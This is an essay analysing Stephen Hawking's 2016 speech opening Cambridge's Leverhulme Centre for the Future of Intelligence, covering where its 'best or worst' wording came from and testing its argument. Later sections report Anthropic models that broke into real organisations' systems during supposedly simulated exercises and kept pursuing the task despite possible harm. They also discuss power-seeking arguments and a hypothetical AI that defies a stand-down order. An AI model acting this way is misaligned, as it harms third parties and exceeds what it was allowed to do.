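# Stephen Hawking's 2016 speech on AI as the best or worst thing to happen to humanity

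## What Hawking said, and the centre he was opening

On 19 October 2016 the physicist Stephen Hawking gave a speech in Cambridge to open the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a research centre for studying artificial intelligence (AI) and what it may mean for humanity. AI is the attempt to make computers do things that people need intelligence to do. Hawking said that powerful AI would turn out to be the best thing ever to happen to humanity or the worst, and that nobody yet knew which. The full text of the speech survives and is about 400 words long.

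Hawking was then 74 and had spent most of his career at Cambridge, where he held the Lucasian chair of mathematics for thirty years. Physicists knew him for predicting that black holes give off radiation, and the public knew him for his best-seller *A Brief History of Time*. Motor neurone disease had left him almost completely paralysed, and he spoke through a computer.

The University of Cambridge (2016) had announced the event the day before, giving the venue as the David Attenborough Building in the middle of the city and quoting the line about the best and the worst. Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering and CFI's deputy director, introduced the talk, according to the engineering department's notice *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre for the Future* (University of Cambridge, 2016). Margaret Boden of the University of Sussex, a pioneer of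 the field and a member of CFI's advisory board, also spoke. She called AI "hugely exciting" and saw the danger in its limitations and in people's uncritical use of it, a different worry from Hawking's.

### The speech from beginning to end

Hawking began with a joke, according to *LCFI Launch*, the transcript on CFI's website (Hawking, 2016). He said that we spend a great deal of time studying history, which is "mostly the history of stupidity", so it was a welcome change that people were studying the future of intelligence instead. His first serious point was that intelligence is central to being human, and that everything civilisation has achieved came from it, from mastering fire to farming to understanding the cosmos.

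Hawking then said he believed there was "no deep difference between what can be achieved by a biological brain" and what a computer can achieve. He said it followed that computers can, in theory, emulate human intelligence and exceed it. He did not say when or how this would happen.

Researchers have terms for the stages he was pointing to, though none appears in the launch speech. Human-level AI matches people in every area, while a superintelligence greatly exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. A much-discussed route from the first to the second is the intelligence explosion, the rapid rise in ability that could follow if AI systems repeatedly designed better AI systems.

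Hawking also did not say why a computer should overtake a brain once it had caught up. Huw Price, the Cambridge philosopher who led CFI, gave a reason the following week in *We need the best of human intelligence* (Price, 2016). He pointed out that a human brain has to fit through a birth canal and runs on about 20 watts, and that a machine has neither limit. He also quoted a lecture from 1951, 65 years before Hawking's speech, in which the computing pioneer Alan Turing said he thought that once machine thinking had begun "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

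Hawking then moved from theory to the state of the field, which he said was progressing rapidly and attracting enormous investment. He named two recent landmarks, self-driving cars and a computer's victory at the board game Go, and predicted that they would "pale against what the coming decades will bring".

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company Google DeepMind, had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, so AlphaGo had learned to judge which moves looked promising, first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. Self-driving cars were at an earlier stage, and companies were testing them on public roads, generally with a person at the wheel ready to take over. Ghahramani had said in December 2015 that machines had near-human ability at many cognitive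 tasks, such as recognising images, translating and driving. Each system did its own job and little else. Mendoza, writing for Imperial College London in *Artificial intelligence*, said a machine with the general intelligence of a person could "only be dreamed of". Companies were still investing in AI. *Stephen Hawking opens British artificial intelligence hub* (Guihaire, 2016), a report from the launch for the news agency AFP, mentioned Google's new phone with AI built in, personal assistants from Apple and Microsoft, and investments by Sony and Volkswagen.

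The next part of the speech was about hopes, and at nearly 90 words it is longer than the part about dangers, which has about 65. Hawking said that we cannot predict what we might achieve once AI amplifies our own minds. Perhaps, he said, the new technology would let people undo some of the damage that industrialisation had done to nature, and "surely we will aim to finally eradicate disease and poverty". He presented repairing nature as a possibility and ending disease and poverty as an aim. *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, the University of Cambridge's news report of the evening, made the stronger claim that AI "has the power to eradicate poverty and disease". It also has Hawking praising "a computer game winning at the game of Go", a slip that is not in the transcript printed underneath. Hawking said without qualification that AI would transform every aspect of our lives,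 and that success in creating it could be "the biggest event in the history of our civilisation".

In the next sentence, Hawking warned that creating AI could also be the last such event, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". He was describing what is technically called an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

He then listed four dangers:

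- powerful autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a person deciding each time;
- "new ways for the few to oppress the many";
- great disruption to the economy;
- an AI that develops a will of its own, "a will that is in conflict with ours".

Hawking was more confident about some of these dangers than others. He said that AI *will* bring dangers like the weapons and the oppression, and that it *will* disrupt the economy, but only that it *could* develop a will of its own in the future. With the weapons and the oppression, people would be using AI to harm other people. Only in the last case would the AI itself be the opponent.

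The research field that addresses that last danger is alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want from it. Stephen Cave, CFI's executive director, told Guihaire that the centre's ethical work concerned "how to ensure intelligent artificial systems have goals aligned with human values". He added that people need to be very sure such systems are trustworthy before handing important decisions to them.

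Hawking reached the best-or-worst sentence only after all this, introducing it with "in short" as a summary of the hopes and dangers he had just described. According to the transcript, he said that powerful AI will turn out to be "either the best, or the worst thing" in human experience, and added, "We do not yet know which." He said this uncertainty was why he and a few others had called for more research in 2014, referring to a newspaper article he had written with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. He was very glad, he said, "that someone was listening to me!" He called the new centre's research "crucial to the future of our civilisation and of our species" and ended by wishing everyone luck.

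### The centre

Hawking already knew some of the people who had been listening. Five years earlier, Price had shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, and they talked about how little research anyone was doing on global catastrophes (CSER, 2021). With the astronomer Martin Rees, they founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge.

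The founders announced it before they had premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, a progress report posted nine months after the launch. They did have well-known supporters. Hawking joined the advisory board, and The Independent's *Stephen Hawking's on the team* described him as "probably the world's most famous living scientist". The newspaper listed bioterrorism, food shortages and "malign computers" among the catastrophes for the new group to study.

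In its *Note on Stephen Hawking* (2018), published on the day he died, CSER thanked Hawking for helping it get started between 2011 and 2015 and for staying on its scientific advisory board afterwards. Russell and Tegmark sat on the same board, as the University of Cambridge (2014) mentioned when it drew attention to their call for research. The 2014 appeal and the 2016 centre thus came largely from the same circle of people.

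The money for CFI came from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research. The trust had invited universities to compete for a new kind of grant with proposals that showed "bold, disruptive thinking", and it chose four. Each was to receive up to £10 million over ten years, according to the trust's newsletter (Leverhulme Trust, 2016). The other three were centres for forensic science at Dundee, materials design at Liverpool and climate change mitigation at Sheffield. The trust expected CFI to develop a new research field on the long-term impacts of AI.

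When the University of Cambridge (2015) announced the award on 3 December 2015, it said the proposal was developed with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director. Cambridge's humanities research centre, CRASSH, also helped. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) valued the award at just over 15 million US dollars. By the evening of the launch, the £10 million grant was worth 12.3 million dollars because the pound had fallen after Britain voted to leave the European Union.

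CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) described CFI as "a stand-alone centre" that would collaborate closely with CSER. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted it to build on CSER's work on the risks of advanced AI and place them in a wider context, including questions such as what different kinds of intelligence there are. CFI would focus on AI rather than on catastrophe from any source, as CSER did, and would study the technology's benefits as well as its risks, in both the near and long term. Cambridge billed it as the first centre to cover that whole range. That claim needs qualifying because Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which joined CFI as a partner, had been at work since 2005 and, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015), was already the world's largest institute working on the long-term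 prospect of smarter-than-human AI.

The centre was based in Cambridge's School of Arts and Humanities, with branches, called spokes, at three other universities. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, led the spoke at Oxford. Murray Shanahan, who worked on cognitive robotics, led the one at Imperial College London, and Russell led the one at the University of California, Berkeley. Price was academic director. The Long and Short's *'Every aspect of our lives will be transformed'* (2016), published the morning after the launch, describes Cave, who ran the centre with Price, as a writer, philosopher and former diplomat.

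The University of Cambridge said the centre's first phase would last three years and include seven projects. It named four of them: "Trust and transparency", "Policy and responsible innovation", one on rules for autonomous weapons, and one on the role of values in the science of intelligence. The exact number of projects is slightly uncertain, because The Sociable's *Stephen Hawking inaugurates artificial intelligence research center at Cambridge* (2016) listed nine titles the next day, and Price, in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, a later description for philosophers of science, gave the number as ten. Most of the projects involved more than one university. Price also expected them to draw researchers from other fields into work on AI.

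The nine project titles match some of Hawking's four dangers better than others. One project was on how to regulate autonomous weapons. Another, "The Value Alignment Problem", corresponded to the danger of an AI with a conflicting will. Its surviving description, in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Completed Projects*, says it aimed to prevent AI systems from "inadvertently acting in ways inimical to human values". The word "inadvertently" makes this aim broader than the danger Hawking described, because a system with badly chosen goals can do harm without having anything that anyone would call a will.

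The project closest to Hawking's warning about the few oppressing the many was on politics and democracy, and examined what kind of politics could control AI. "Trust and Transparency", led by Adrian Weller, was about making AI systems reliable and their workings open to inspection. Other projects covered subjects that Hawking had not raised. One compared kinds of intelligence across psychology, neuroscience and computer science, and another examined whether an AI could be an agent or a person. None of the nine titles mentions jobs or the economy, although Hawking had said that economic disruption would certainly come. Price thought that the short-term effects of AI, including those on jobs, were already getting much of the attention. Borrowing an image from Tallinn, he compared the situation to sending humanity into space in a fleet of giant ships. The ships must be safe and everyone aboard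 must have food and a bed, but somebody also has to work out where the fleet is going.

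## Where the wording came from

Hawking's remark about the best and the worst was at least three years old when he opened CFI, and he was not the first to make it. In 2013 Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who signed the 2014 article with him, wrote *Life As We Know It* for Edge, a website that puts one question a year to scientists and writers. In the essay, Tegmark discussed the singularity, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's name for an intelligence explosion that would make the future impossible to predict reliably. Tegmark thought it might solve most of our problems, even mortality, or destroy everything we care about. He called for far more research even if a singularity was unlikely.

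Hawking first put his name to the line in a four-author article published in the Huffington Post in April 2014. The blogger Eugene Wei quoted its closing lines in *We should take Skynet seriously*. The Independent published the British version in May as *Stephen Hawking*, a headline that named only one of the four authors. Tegmark returned to the theme in a second Edge essay, *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015).

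In October 2015 Hawking answered questions from the public on Reddit, and Tegmark (2015) reposted the answers in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A recent graduate in AI asked whether Hawking was warning about current systems or the distant future. Hawking replied that he meant the distant future. He advised readers not to trust anyone who claimed to know for sure whether human-level AI would arrive in their lifetime, and then gave his own version of the "best or worst" line.

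Within two months, the University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence*, which announced the grant for CFI, quoted the Reddit answer directly after a remark by Stuart Russell. It introduced the answer with the words "Professor Stephen Hawking agrees", although Hawking had been replying to the graduate. The final wording was ready by the morning of 18 October 2016, when the university put it in a press release for the next day's launch, so the line was prepared in advance. The release also contains "We do not yet know which" and a sentence about the centre's research from near the end of the speech, with one small difference: the research "will be crucial" in the release and "is crucial" in the transcript.

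Hawking kept using the line after the launch. He spoke by video to a technology conference in Beijing on 27 April 2017, a date that comes from CGTN's *Will AI really lead to human extinction, as Hawking suggested at GMIC?* (2017). The Chinese science outlet zhishifenzi (2017) printed the full text. On 6 November he addressed the Web Summit in Lisbon, which Detrick (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty*, reported for Fortune the next day. Lucy Ingham, in *Stephen Hawking*, an article from the month he died, quoted that speech at length. His posthumous book *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018) has the line once more, in the chapter *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*

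| Date | Where | What the line is about | Key words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Tegmark's first essay for Edge | the singularity | "could be the best or worst thing" |
| April–May 2014 | the 2014 article, in The Independent | AI | "potentially the best or worst thing" |
| 2015 | Tegmark's second Edge essay | machines that truly think | "Whether it will be the best or worst thing" |
| October 2015 | Hawking's Reddit answers, reposted by Tegmark | human-level AI and beyond | "likely to be either the best or worst thing" |
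| December 2015 | University of Cambridge, announcing CFI | human-level AI and beyond | the Reddit wording |
| 18 October 2016 | University of Cambridge, press release | the rise of powerful AI | "will be either the best or the worst thing" |
| 19 October 2016 | the launch speech, in the University of Cambridge transcript | the rise of powerful AI | "will be either the best, or the worst thing" |
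| April 2017 | Beijing speech, in zhishifenzi | the rise of powerful AI | "will be either the best thing, or the worst" |
| November 2017 | Lisbon speech, in Ingham | the rise of powerful AI | "will be either the best or the worst thing" |
| 2018 | *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* | super-intelligent AI | "would be either the best or the worst thing" |

Up to the launch, Hawking hedged the line less each time he used it. Something that is "potentially" the best or worst thing may be neither. By October 2015 his wording made a middling result unlikely, and a year later it excluded one. The subject also became vaguer. Tegmark had been writing about a singularity, which would be an enormous event by definition, whereas "powerful AI" could mean much less.

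Tegmark had used "will" before Hawking did, but he added that whether AI would be the best or the worst thing "depends on how we prepare for it". Hawking's best-or-worst sentence has no such condition, although he had said a few lines earlier in the launch speech that people might learn to avoid the risks.

Hawking did not strengthen the wording further after 2016. In Beijing he put "I believe" in front of it. In the book he wrote about what a superintelligence "would be", so the claim applies only if such a system arrives. The book's version is closer to what Tegmark wrote in 2013 than to what Hawking said at CFI.

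### The 2014 article and the launch speech

Much of the launch speech is the 2014 article, shortened and brought up to date.

| Passage | 2014 article, in The Independent | Launch speech, in the University of Cambridge transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of research | "is now progressing rapidly" | "is now progressing rapidly" |
| Recent landmarks | self-driving cars, a computer's win at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana | self-driving cars, a computer's win at Go |
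| What comes next | "will probably pale against what the coming decades will bring" | "will surely pale against what the coming decades will bring" |
| Success in creating AI | "would be the biggest event in human history" | "could be the biggest event in the history of our civilisation" |
| The risk | "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks" | "could also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks" |

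In 2016 Hawking was surer than in the earlier text that later achievements would dwarf the present ones, since "probably" became "surely", but less sure that success would be the biggest event of all, since "would" became "could". The speech also replaced human history with the history of our civilisation. The last event in human history sounds like extinction, whereas people could survive the end of a civilisation.

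The 2014 article listed the eradication of war, disease and poverty as hopes, but the launch speech includes only disease and poverty. The speech also omits the intelligence explosion. In 2014 the four authors had credited that idea to the mathematician Irving Good and imagined superhuman machines outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing researchers and manipulating political leaders.

They had also sorted the dangers by time: autonomous weapons in the near term, economic upheaval in the medium term and superhuman machines further ahead. They wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". Hawking left this remark out of the launch speech, although it was the article's clearest statement of why advanced AI might be a different kind of problem from other powerful technologies.

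Other omissions have simpler explanations. The article opened with *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film about AI that was then in cinemas but was no longer topical two years later. It compared humanity's response to AI to answering a message from aliens due in a few decades with a promise to leave the lights on. It also argued that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the subject. Hawking could hardly repeat that complaint while opening a new research centre, so he thanked people for listening instead.

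Hawking added the hope that AI might help repair the damage industrialisation had done to nature. He also added two dangers, oppression by the few and an AI with a will of its own. He had already raised the danger of oppression on Reddit, where he said that most people could end up "miserably poor" if the owners of the machines lobbied successfully against sharing the wealth. He thought the trend so far was in that direction.

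### The BBC interview and the claim that Hawking softened

Hawking's best-known statement on AI, that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", is in neither text. He made it to the BBC on 2 December 2014. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he was answering a question about his new communication system, which used a basic form of AI to suggest the words he might want next. He said that a full AI would take off on its own and redesign itself ever faster, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, would be unable to compete.

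The longer quotation in AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) starts more gently, with Hawking saying that the primitive forms of AI already in existence "have proved very useful". The BBC's short summary, *Stephen Hawking*, also reports that he spoke of many benefits from new technology. But he was praising the AI of the time or technology in general, and in the quoted remarks he expressed no hope about the full AI he was warning of.

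Hawking had described both the benefits and the dangers of AI before the 2016 launch speech. He signed the 2014 article, with its hopes of ending war, disease and poverty, seven months before his BBC interview, and he gave another two-sided answer on Reddit in 2015. After the speech, Silicon UK's *Stephen Hawking* reported that he "seems to have mellowed his stance" and now saw potential in AI as well as pitfalls. The speech does look milder if it is compared only with the BBC interview. But he still gave grim warnings after 2016. As Detrick mentioned, he told *Wired* that AI would eventually replace humans entirely, and a week later he told the Lisbon audience he was an optimist.

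Press coverage was partly responsible for the impression that Hawking's view had changed. CNBC reported on the two-sided 2014 article under the headline "Artificial intelligence could end mankind: Hawking", according to The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*. Anyone who had followed Hawking through headlines would have first seen the hopeful half of his view in 2016.

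### The speeches of 2017 and the book

In Beijing, Hawking combined the launch speech with the BBC interview, which put the passage about AI taking off on its own near the one about an AI whose will conflicts with ours. He apologised to the audience for possibly frightening them "with talk of doom".

Whoever prepared Hawking's Beijing and Lisbon speeches evidently took some of the new material from the BBC's 2014 report. For balance, the BBC had included the views of Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter said we cannot know whether a machine cleverer than us would help us infinitely, ignore and sideline us, or conceivably destroy us. Hawking used the same three possibilities in nearly the same words in both speeches. A sentence in both about clever machines that could "swiftly destroy millions of jobs" closely follows the BBC reporter's own wording.

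Carpenter's list fits awkwardly with the best-or-worst sentence because it includes AI ignoring people and pushing them aside, which is plainly not the best outcome and perhaps not the worst. In Lisbon, Hawking used both within a minute or two of each other.

He changed the launch speech in other ways for Lisbon. He now said that success in creating AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation "or the worst", where in Cambridge he had said it could be the last. He had said in 2016 that AI would bring economic disruption, but now said only that it could. He again spoke of an AI with a will of its own, and added that this will "could destroy us". He ended with advice on best practice, effective management and research across disciplines, and told the technology companies in the hall to think about the benefit to society as well as about making AI more capable.

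The chapter in *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* restores much of what Hawking had cut for the launch, including the intelligence explosion, Irving Good, AI outwitting financial markets, the aliens, and the remark about whether AI can be controlled at all. The hope that AI could end war is still missing. The chapter also gives a rough date that was not in the launch speech: if computers keep doubling their speed and memory every eighteen months, they are likely to overtake human intelligence within the next hundred years. In 2014 the four authors expected AI to bring "great wealth and great dislocation" in the medium term. Oddly, the book replaces this warning with a promise of "great prosperity and equality".

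### Who wrote it

Soon after the 2014 article appeared, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote on his blog that The Independent had made Hawking the article's figurehead. If he had to guess, Häggström wrote, he would say Tegmark had initiated and written it, because an earlier text by Tegmark was so similar in content and style.

Tegmark seems to have initiated the article he wrote with Hawking, Russell and Frank Wilczek. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) describes brainstorming meetings at his house in the early days of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he co-founded to reduce the risks of powerful technologies. Students, professors and others rated one another's ideas, and the best became projects, the first of which was the article. The Week, reprinting a Washington Post piece, reported that Tegmark "put together" the article and lined up his three co-authors. Neither account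 settles who drafted which sentences. Scientific American went further and described Hawking's public warnings, citing the one he gave the BBC, as a response to Tegmark's initiative. That is hard to reconcile with the BBC interview, in which the subject came up through a question about Hawking's speech software.

The texts support Häggström up to a point. In his 2013 essay for Edge, Tegmark wrote that "there's no physical law precluding particles" from being arranged to compute better than brains do. He also imagined machines outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing researchers and out-manipulating leaders. The 2014 article repeats all of this with only light changes. The influence continued, since Hawking's later Reddit answer about malice and competence uses the same hydroelectric dam and unlucky anthill as an essay Tegmark wrote earlier the same year.

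One of the article's most quotable lines came from Russell. In *The Future of AI*, his slides for a panel at a 2013 AI conference, he told fellow researchers that success "would be the biggest event in human history", and on the next slide added "and perhaps the last". He reused the first phrase as the title of a 2021 lecture, *The Biggest Event in Human History*. So at least two of the article's four authors supplied wording that Hawking was still using in 2016.

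It is not known how much of the 2014 article Hawking wrote himself. Writing was slow for him, which gave him good reason to reuse sentences already published under his name, whoever first drafted them. Two of his three additions in the launch speech resemble earlier passages in Tegmark's essays. Tegmark had written that whoever controlled the technology would become the most powerful force in the world, and that an AI's goals might one day clash with ours. The third addition, the hope of repairing nature, does not appear in those essays or in Russell's slides, so it is the most likely of the three to have been Hawking's own.

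## The argument, premise by premise

Whoever first drafted the sentences of the launch speech, together they make an argument. Hawking did not number its steps, but they run in this order:

1. Computers can in theory match human intelligence and exceed it, because brains and computers do not differ deeply in what they can achieve.
2. The effects of powerful AI will be very large.
3. An AI could develop a will that conflicts with ours.
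4. Powerful AI will turn out to be either the best thing in human history or the worst, and nobody yet knows which.
5. Research on the future of AI is therefore crucial.

### Computers can match and exceed human intelligence

Hawking gave no reason in the speech to believe that computers can achieve what brains can. The 2014 article in The Independent had given Tegmark's reason, which is that brains are made of particles and no physical law prevents other arrangements of particles from computing better. In a Guardian interview quoted by MIT News, Tegmark described intelligence as simply information processing by moving particles. On that view, we don't need to know how intelligence works to conclude that a machine could have it.

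The claim that AI could exceed human intelligence requires a further step in the argument. On Reddit in 2015, someone asked Hawking whether a creature could become more intelligent than its creator. He answered that humans had evolved to be smarter than their ape-like ancestors, and that Einstein was smarter than his parents. These examples are only loosely comparable to building AI, since neither the apes nor the parents designed their offspring, but they show that greater intelligence can come from something less intelligent.

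The physical argument shows only that some arrangement of matter could outperform a brain, but Hawking was talking about computers, which run programs. If brains do something that no program can reproduce, a superior machine might be possible without being a computer.

Mark Bishop, an AI expert on the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, thought that brains do that. In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, a reply to Hawking's BBC interview, he wrote that he believed computers would always lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight.

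Bishop based his claim about understanding on a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes how Searle imagines himself alone in a room, following a computer program for answering messages in Chinese, a language he does not know. When Chinese characters are slipped under the door, he follows the program and sends back other characters, which leads the people outside to believe that a Chinese speaker is answering them. Searle understands none of the messages. He concludes that a computer running the program would not understand them either, because it would do only what he does.

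Bishop had his own argument about consciousness. He reasoned that if a robot could have conscious sensations, consciousness would have to be everywhere, even in his cup of tea. He found that unacceptable, so he rejected the idea that machines could be conscious.

Both arguments could be sound without refuting Hawking's claim, because he spoke about what computers can achieve, not what they experience. Searle assumes that the answers from his room are as good as a Chinese speaker's, so anyone who wanted legal advice or a battle plan in Chinese could get it there. Tegmark, in his 2013 essay for Edge, thought that advanced machines would probably be conscious, but the physical argument does not depend on this. Bishop himself accepted that AI might threaten humanity's existence through autonomous weapons without ever becoming more intelligent than people.

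Mathematical insight is different, because proving theorems is an achievement. Bishop took this objection from the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that mathematicians establish many of their results in a way that no computation can. But on 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that limits how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical reasoning step by step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several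 independent checkers had passed it.

A defender of Penrose could credit the insight to Alpöge. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. That defence is harder to make for the 377 results that OpenAI released in October. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that most of them came from a single prompt. Some AI proofs can also be understood by people. Human experts have unpacked the AI proof of a weaker statement, the subject of Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Philosophers can still dispute whether Claude has insight, but its supposed absence has not stopped computers from doing new mathematics.

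### The effects will be very large

Margaret Boden, who spoke at the launch with Hawking, told the BBC that she was less convinced than he was that AI was advancing at breakneck pace, and that she was not worrying about imminent extinction. She was scared instead by the current enthusiasm, especially in Japan, for using robots to care for old and sick people. She thought society would have to ask whether this was dehumanising. After decades in the field, she still did not see robots replacing people in work that calls for empathy.

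Boden doubted that AI would advance quickly, but Hawking's argument depends on how large its effects would be. Farming spread slowly and still changed how nearly everyone lives. If Boden was right, researchers would have more time, but the stakes would be the same. In mathematics, at least, progress has since been very quick. The AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis was reported in October 2026, and the full hypothesis was settled the next month. This is weak evidence about care homes, where Boden worried that people would use robots even if the robots were bad at the job.

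A fierce critic of Hawking, replying to the launch speech in The Conversation in October 2016, dismissed killer robots as "fanciful" but still predicted that AI would create tremendous wealth and leave many people without jobs. The industrial revolution had created work for those it displaced, but the critic warned that this time machines might be better at every possible job, leaving some people with no work to move to.

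The hope of ending disease matters to the argument because people value health so highly. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) recalls an earlier model in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. He was surprised to find that people should be willing to run relatively large risks if AI also lowers death rates. Someone who would otherwise die of cancer gains years of life, and a richer person who already has most of what money can buy values extra years more than extra income. Because Jones assumed the medical gains, his result shows how much depends on Hawking's hope but not how likely it is to come true.

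### An AI could develop a will that conflicts with ours

A year before he warned of an AI with a will of its own, Hawking had described the danger differently. A teacher of AI asked him on Reddit what to tell students who thought he believed in evil machines. Hawking said, in answers that Tegmark reposted, that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He argued that a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at accomplishing its goals, and that people would be in trouble if those goals differed from theirs. He compared humanity to ants whose anthill is in the way of a planned hydroelectric dam, where the engineer wants green energy and has nothing against ants.

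The conflict in this example doesn't require a human-like will. A chess program chooses moves that lead towards checkmate, and this goal conflicts with its opponent's even though the program has no feelings about winning. Hawking also explained how a conflict could grow out of a harmless goal, crediting the argument to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Whatever a system's goal is, the system is usually more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and has more resources. A very intelligent AI would therefore probably try to survive and to acquire resources, and it might take them from people.

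The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Scientific American, objects that stories of AI doom "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He suggests that a machine could be brilliant at solving problems and have no wish to dominate anyone. Hawking had already accepted part of this, telling a biologist on Reddit that people should not expect an AI to have the goals of an evolved creature. But Omohundro's argument does not depend on a wish to dominate, so Pinker's objection applies mainly to the phrase "a will of its own", which does sound like a rebellious creature.

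Like Hawking, the reply in The Conversation played down malice, but it blamed human incompetence rather than the machine's competence. In its hypothetical example, an AI controls the American nuclear arsenal during the Cold War. A reactor melts down, and the AI mistakes the fallout for a Soviet attack. When the president orders it in a shaky voice to stand down, the AI takes his tone as a sign that someone is coercing him and launches the missiles.

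This AI has the goal its makers wanted but gets the facts wrong, whereas the dam engineer has her facts right and does not care about ants. A more capable AI would be less likely to cause the first kind of disaster, because it would recognise a meltdown, but it could be more likely to cause the second, because it would be better at building dams. Hawking's concern about superintelligence depends on the second kind of failure.

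The behaviour of Anthropic's models in four incidents had elements of both. The models had been told that their cybersecurity exercises were simulated, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic found that the models tended to misread evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they were reckless, meaning that they kept pursuing the task when this could do harm.

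In the most serious case, Anthropic's researchers reran the model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Making the surroundings look more real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, which a simple mistake about the facts would not explain.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to evade oversight and no coordination between models. The models' behaviour was much closer to Hawking's example of the dam than to a machine with a will of its own. The models were also far short of superintelligence, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

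### The outcome will be either the best or the worst

Taken literally, Hawking's best-or-worst sentence allows only two outcomes. It can also mean that possible outcomes range very widely, or that the outcome depends on what people do. Hawking's own warning of "new ways for the few to oppress the many" is a case for testing these readings.

Hawking's claim that AI can only be the best thing in human history or the worst fails if read literally, because nothing in the launch speech rules out outcomes in between. Suppose that AI cures most diseases and makes the owners of the machines enormously rich, and that the owners use AI to watch and control everyone else. People would live longer but have less freedom. This would not be the best thing ever to happen to humanity, and it could be the worst if the oppression were worldwide and permanent. But the oppression might cover only some countries,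 last only thirty years, or leave most people healthier and slightly less free than before.

The best-or-worst premise also fails for wealth. In his Reddit answer about machine owners, Hawking contrasted mass poverty with luxurious leisure for everyone, but a society can share a tenth or half of the wealth.

The claim about a wide range easily passes the test, because an oppressive but healthy world falls within the range. It is also the weakest of the three, because it includes no probabilities, and Boden could have accepted it while thinking both extremes very unlikely.

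The claim that the outcome depends on people is plausible for the oppressive world, where laws and taxes could make the difference, but less certain for a superintelligence. The 2014 article had warned that AI's long-term impact depended on whether anyone could control it at all. If nobody could, people's choices would matter only until they switched it on. A wide range of outcomes does not by itself give people any influence. Before anyone could deflect an asteroid, for example, people had no control over whether one hit the Earth, even though the difference between a hit and a miss was immense.

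The Conversation's reply objected to the two-outcome picture on different grounds. It said that technology companies had cast themselves as gods who could either extinguish humanity or make it immortal, and that this "binary vision" thrived because it flattered them. It added that researchers who warned of doom gained funding and the company of the tech elite. Most of the reply had appeared in May, before the launch speech, in a nearly identical text, *Fear Humans, Not Artificial Intelligence* (Love, 2016), which suggests that the cognitive scientist Bradley Love wrote both. In the May text, the "vision" that flattered the industry was only one of doom, and the word "binary" was added in October.

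Nature later made a related complaint, that talk of an all-powerful AI "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Both may be right about who benefits. That is a reason to be careful when a company's chief executive talks about extinction, but Hawking was not selling AI, and a claim can be true even if people profit from it.

The reply's technical claims have aged unevenly. It said that the methods behind the victory at Go refined technology from the 1980s, with "no qualitative breakthroughs in approach", and that the gains came from more data and more computing power. Both did go on to produce much of the progress, but in 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. The reply also described systems that each maximised one well-defined objective, such as winning a game, whereas a single large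 language model can now write, program and do mathematics.

The reply also compared an AI disaster to an autopilot malfunction, a comparison that now looks too narrow. In Anthropic's incidents, the models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run and found ways around obstacles, which no failing autopilot does. But the reply was right that trouble starts when an objective is hard to define. The instructions in those exercises specified what the models should find but not where they were allowed to look.

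### Research is therefore crucial

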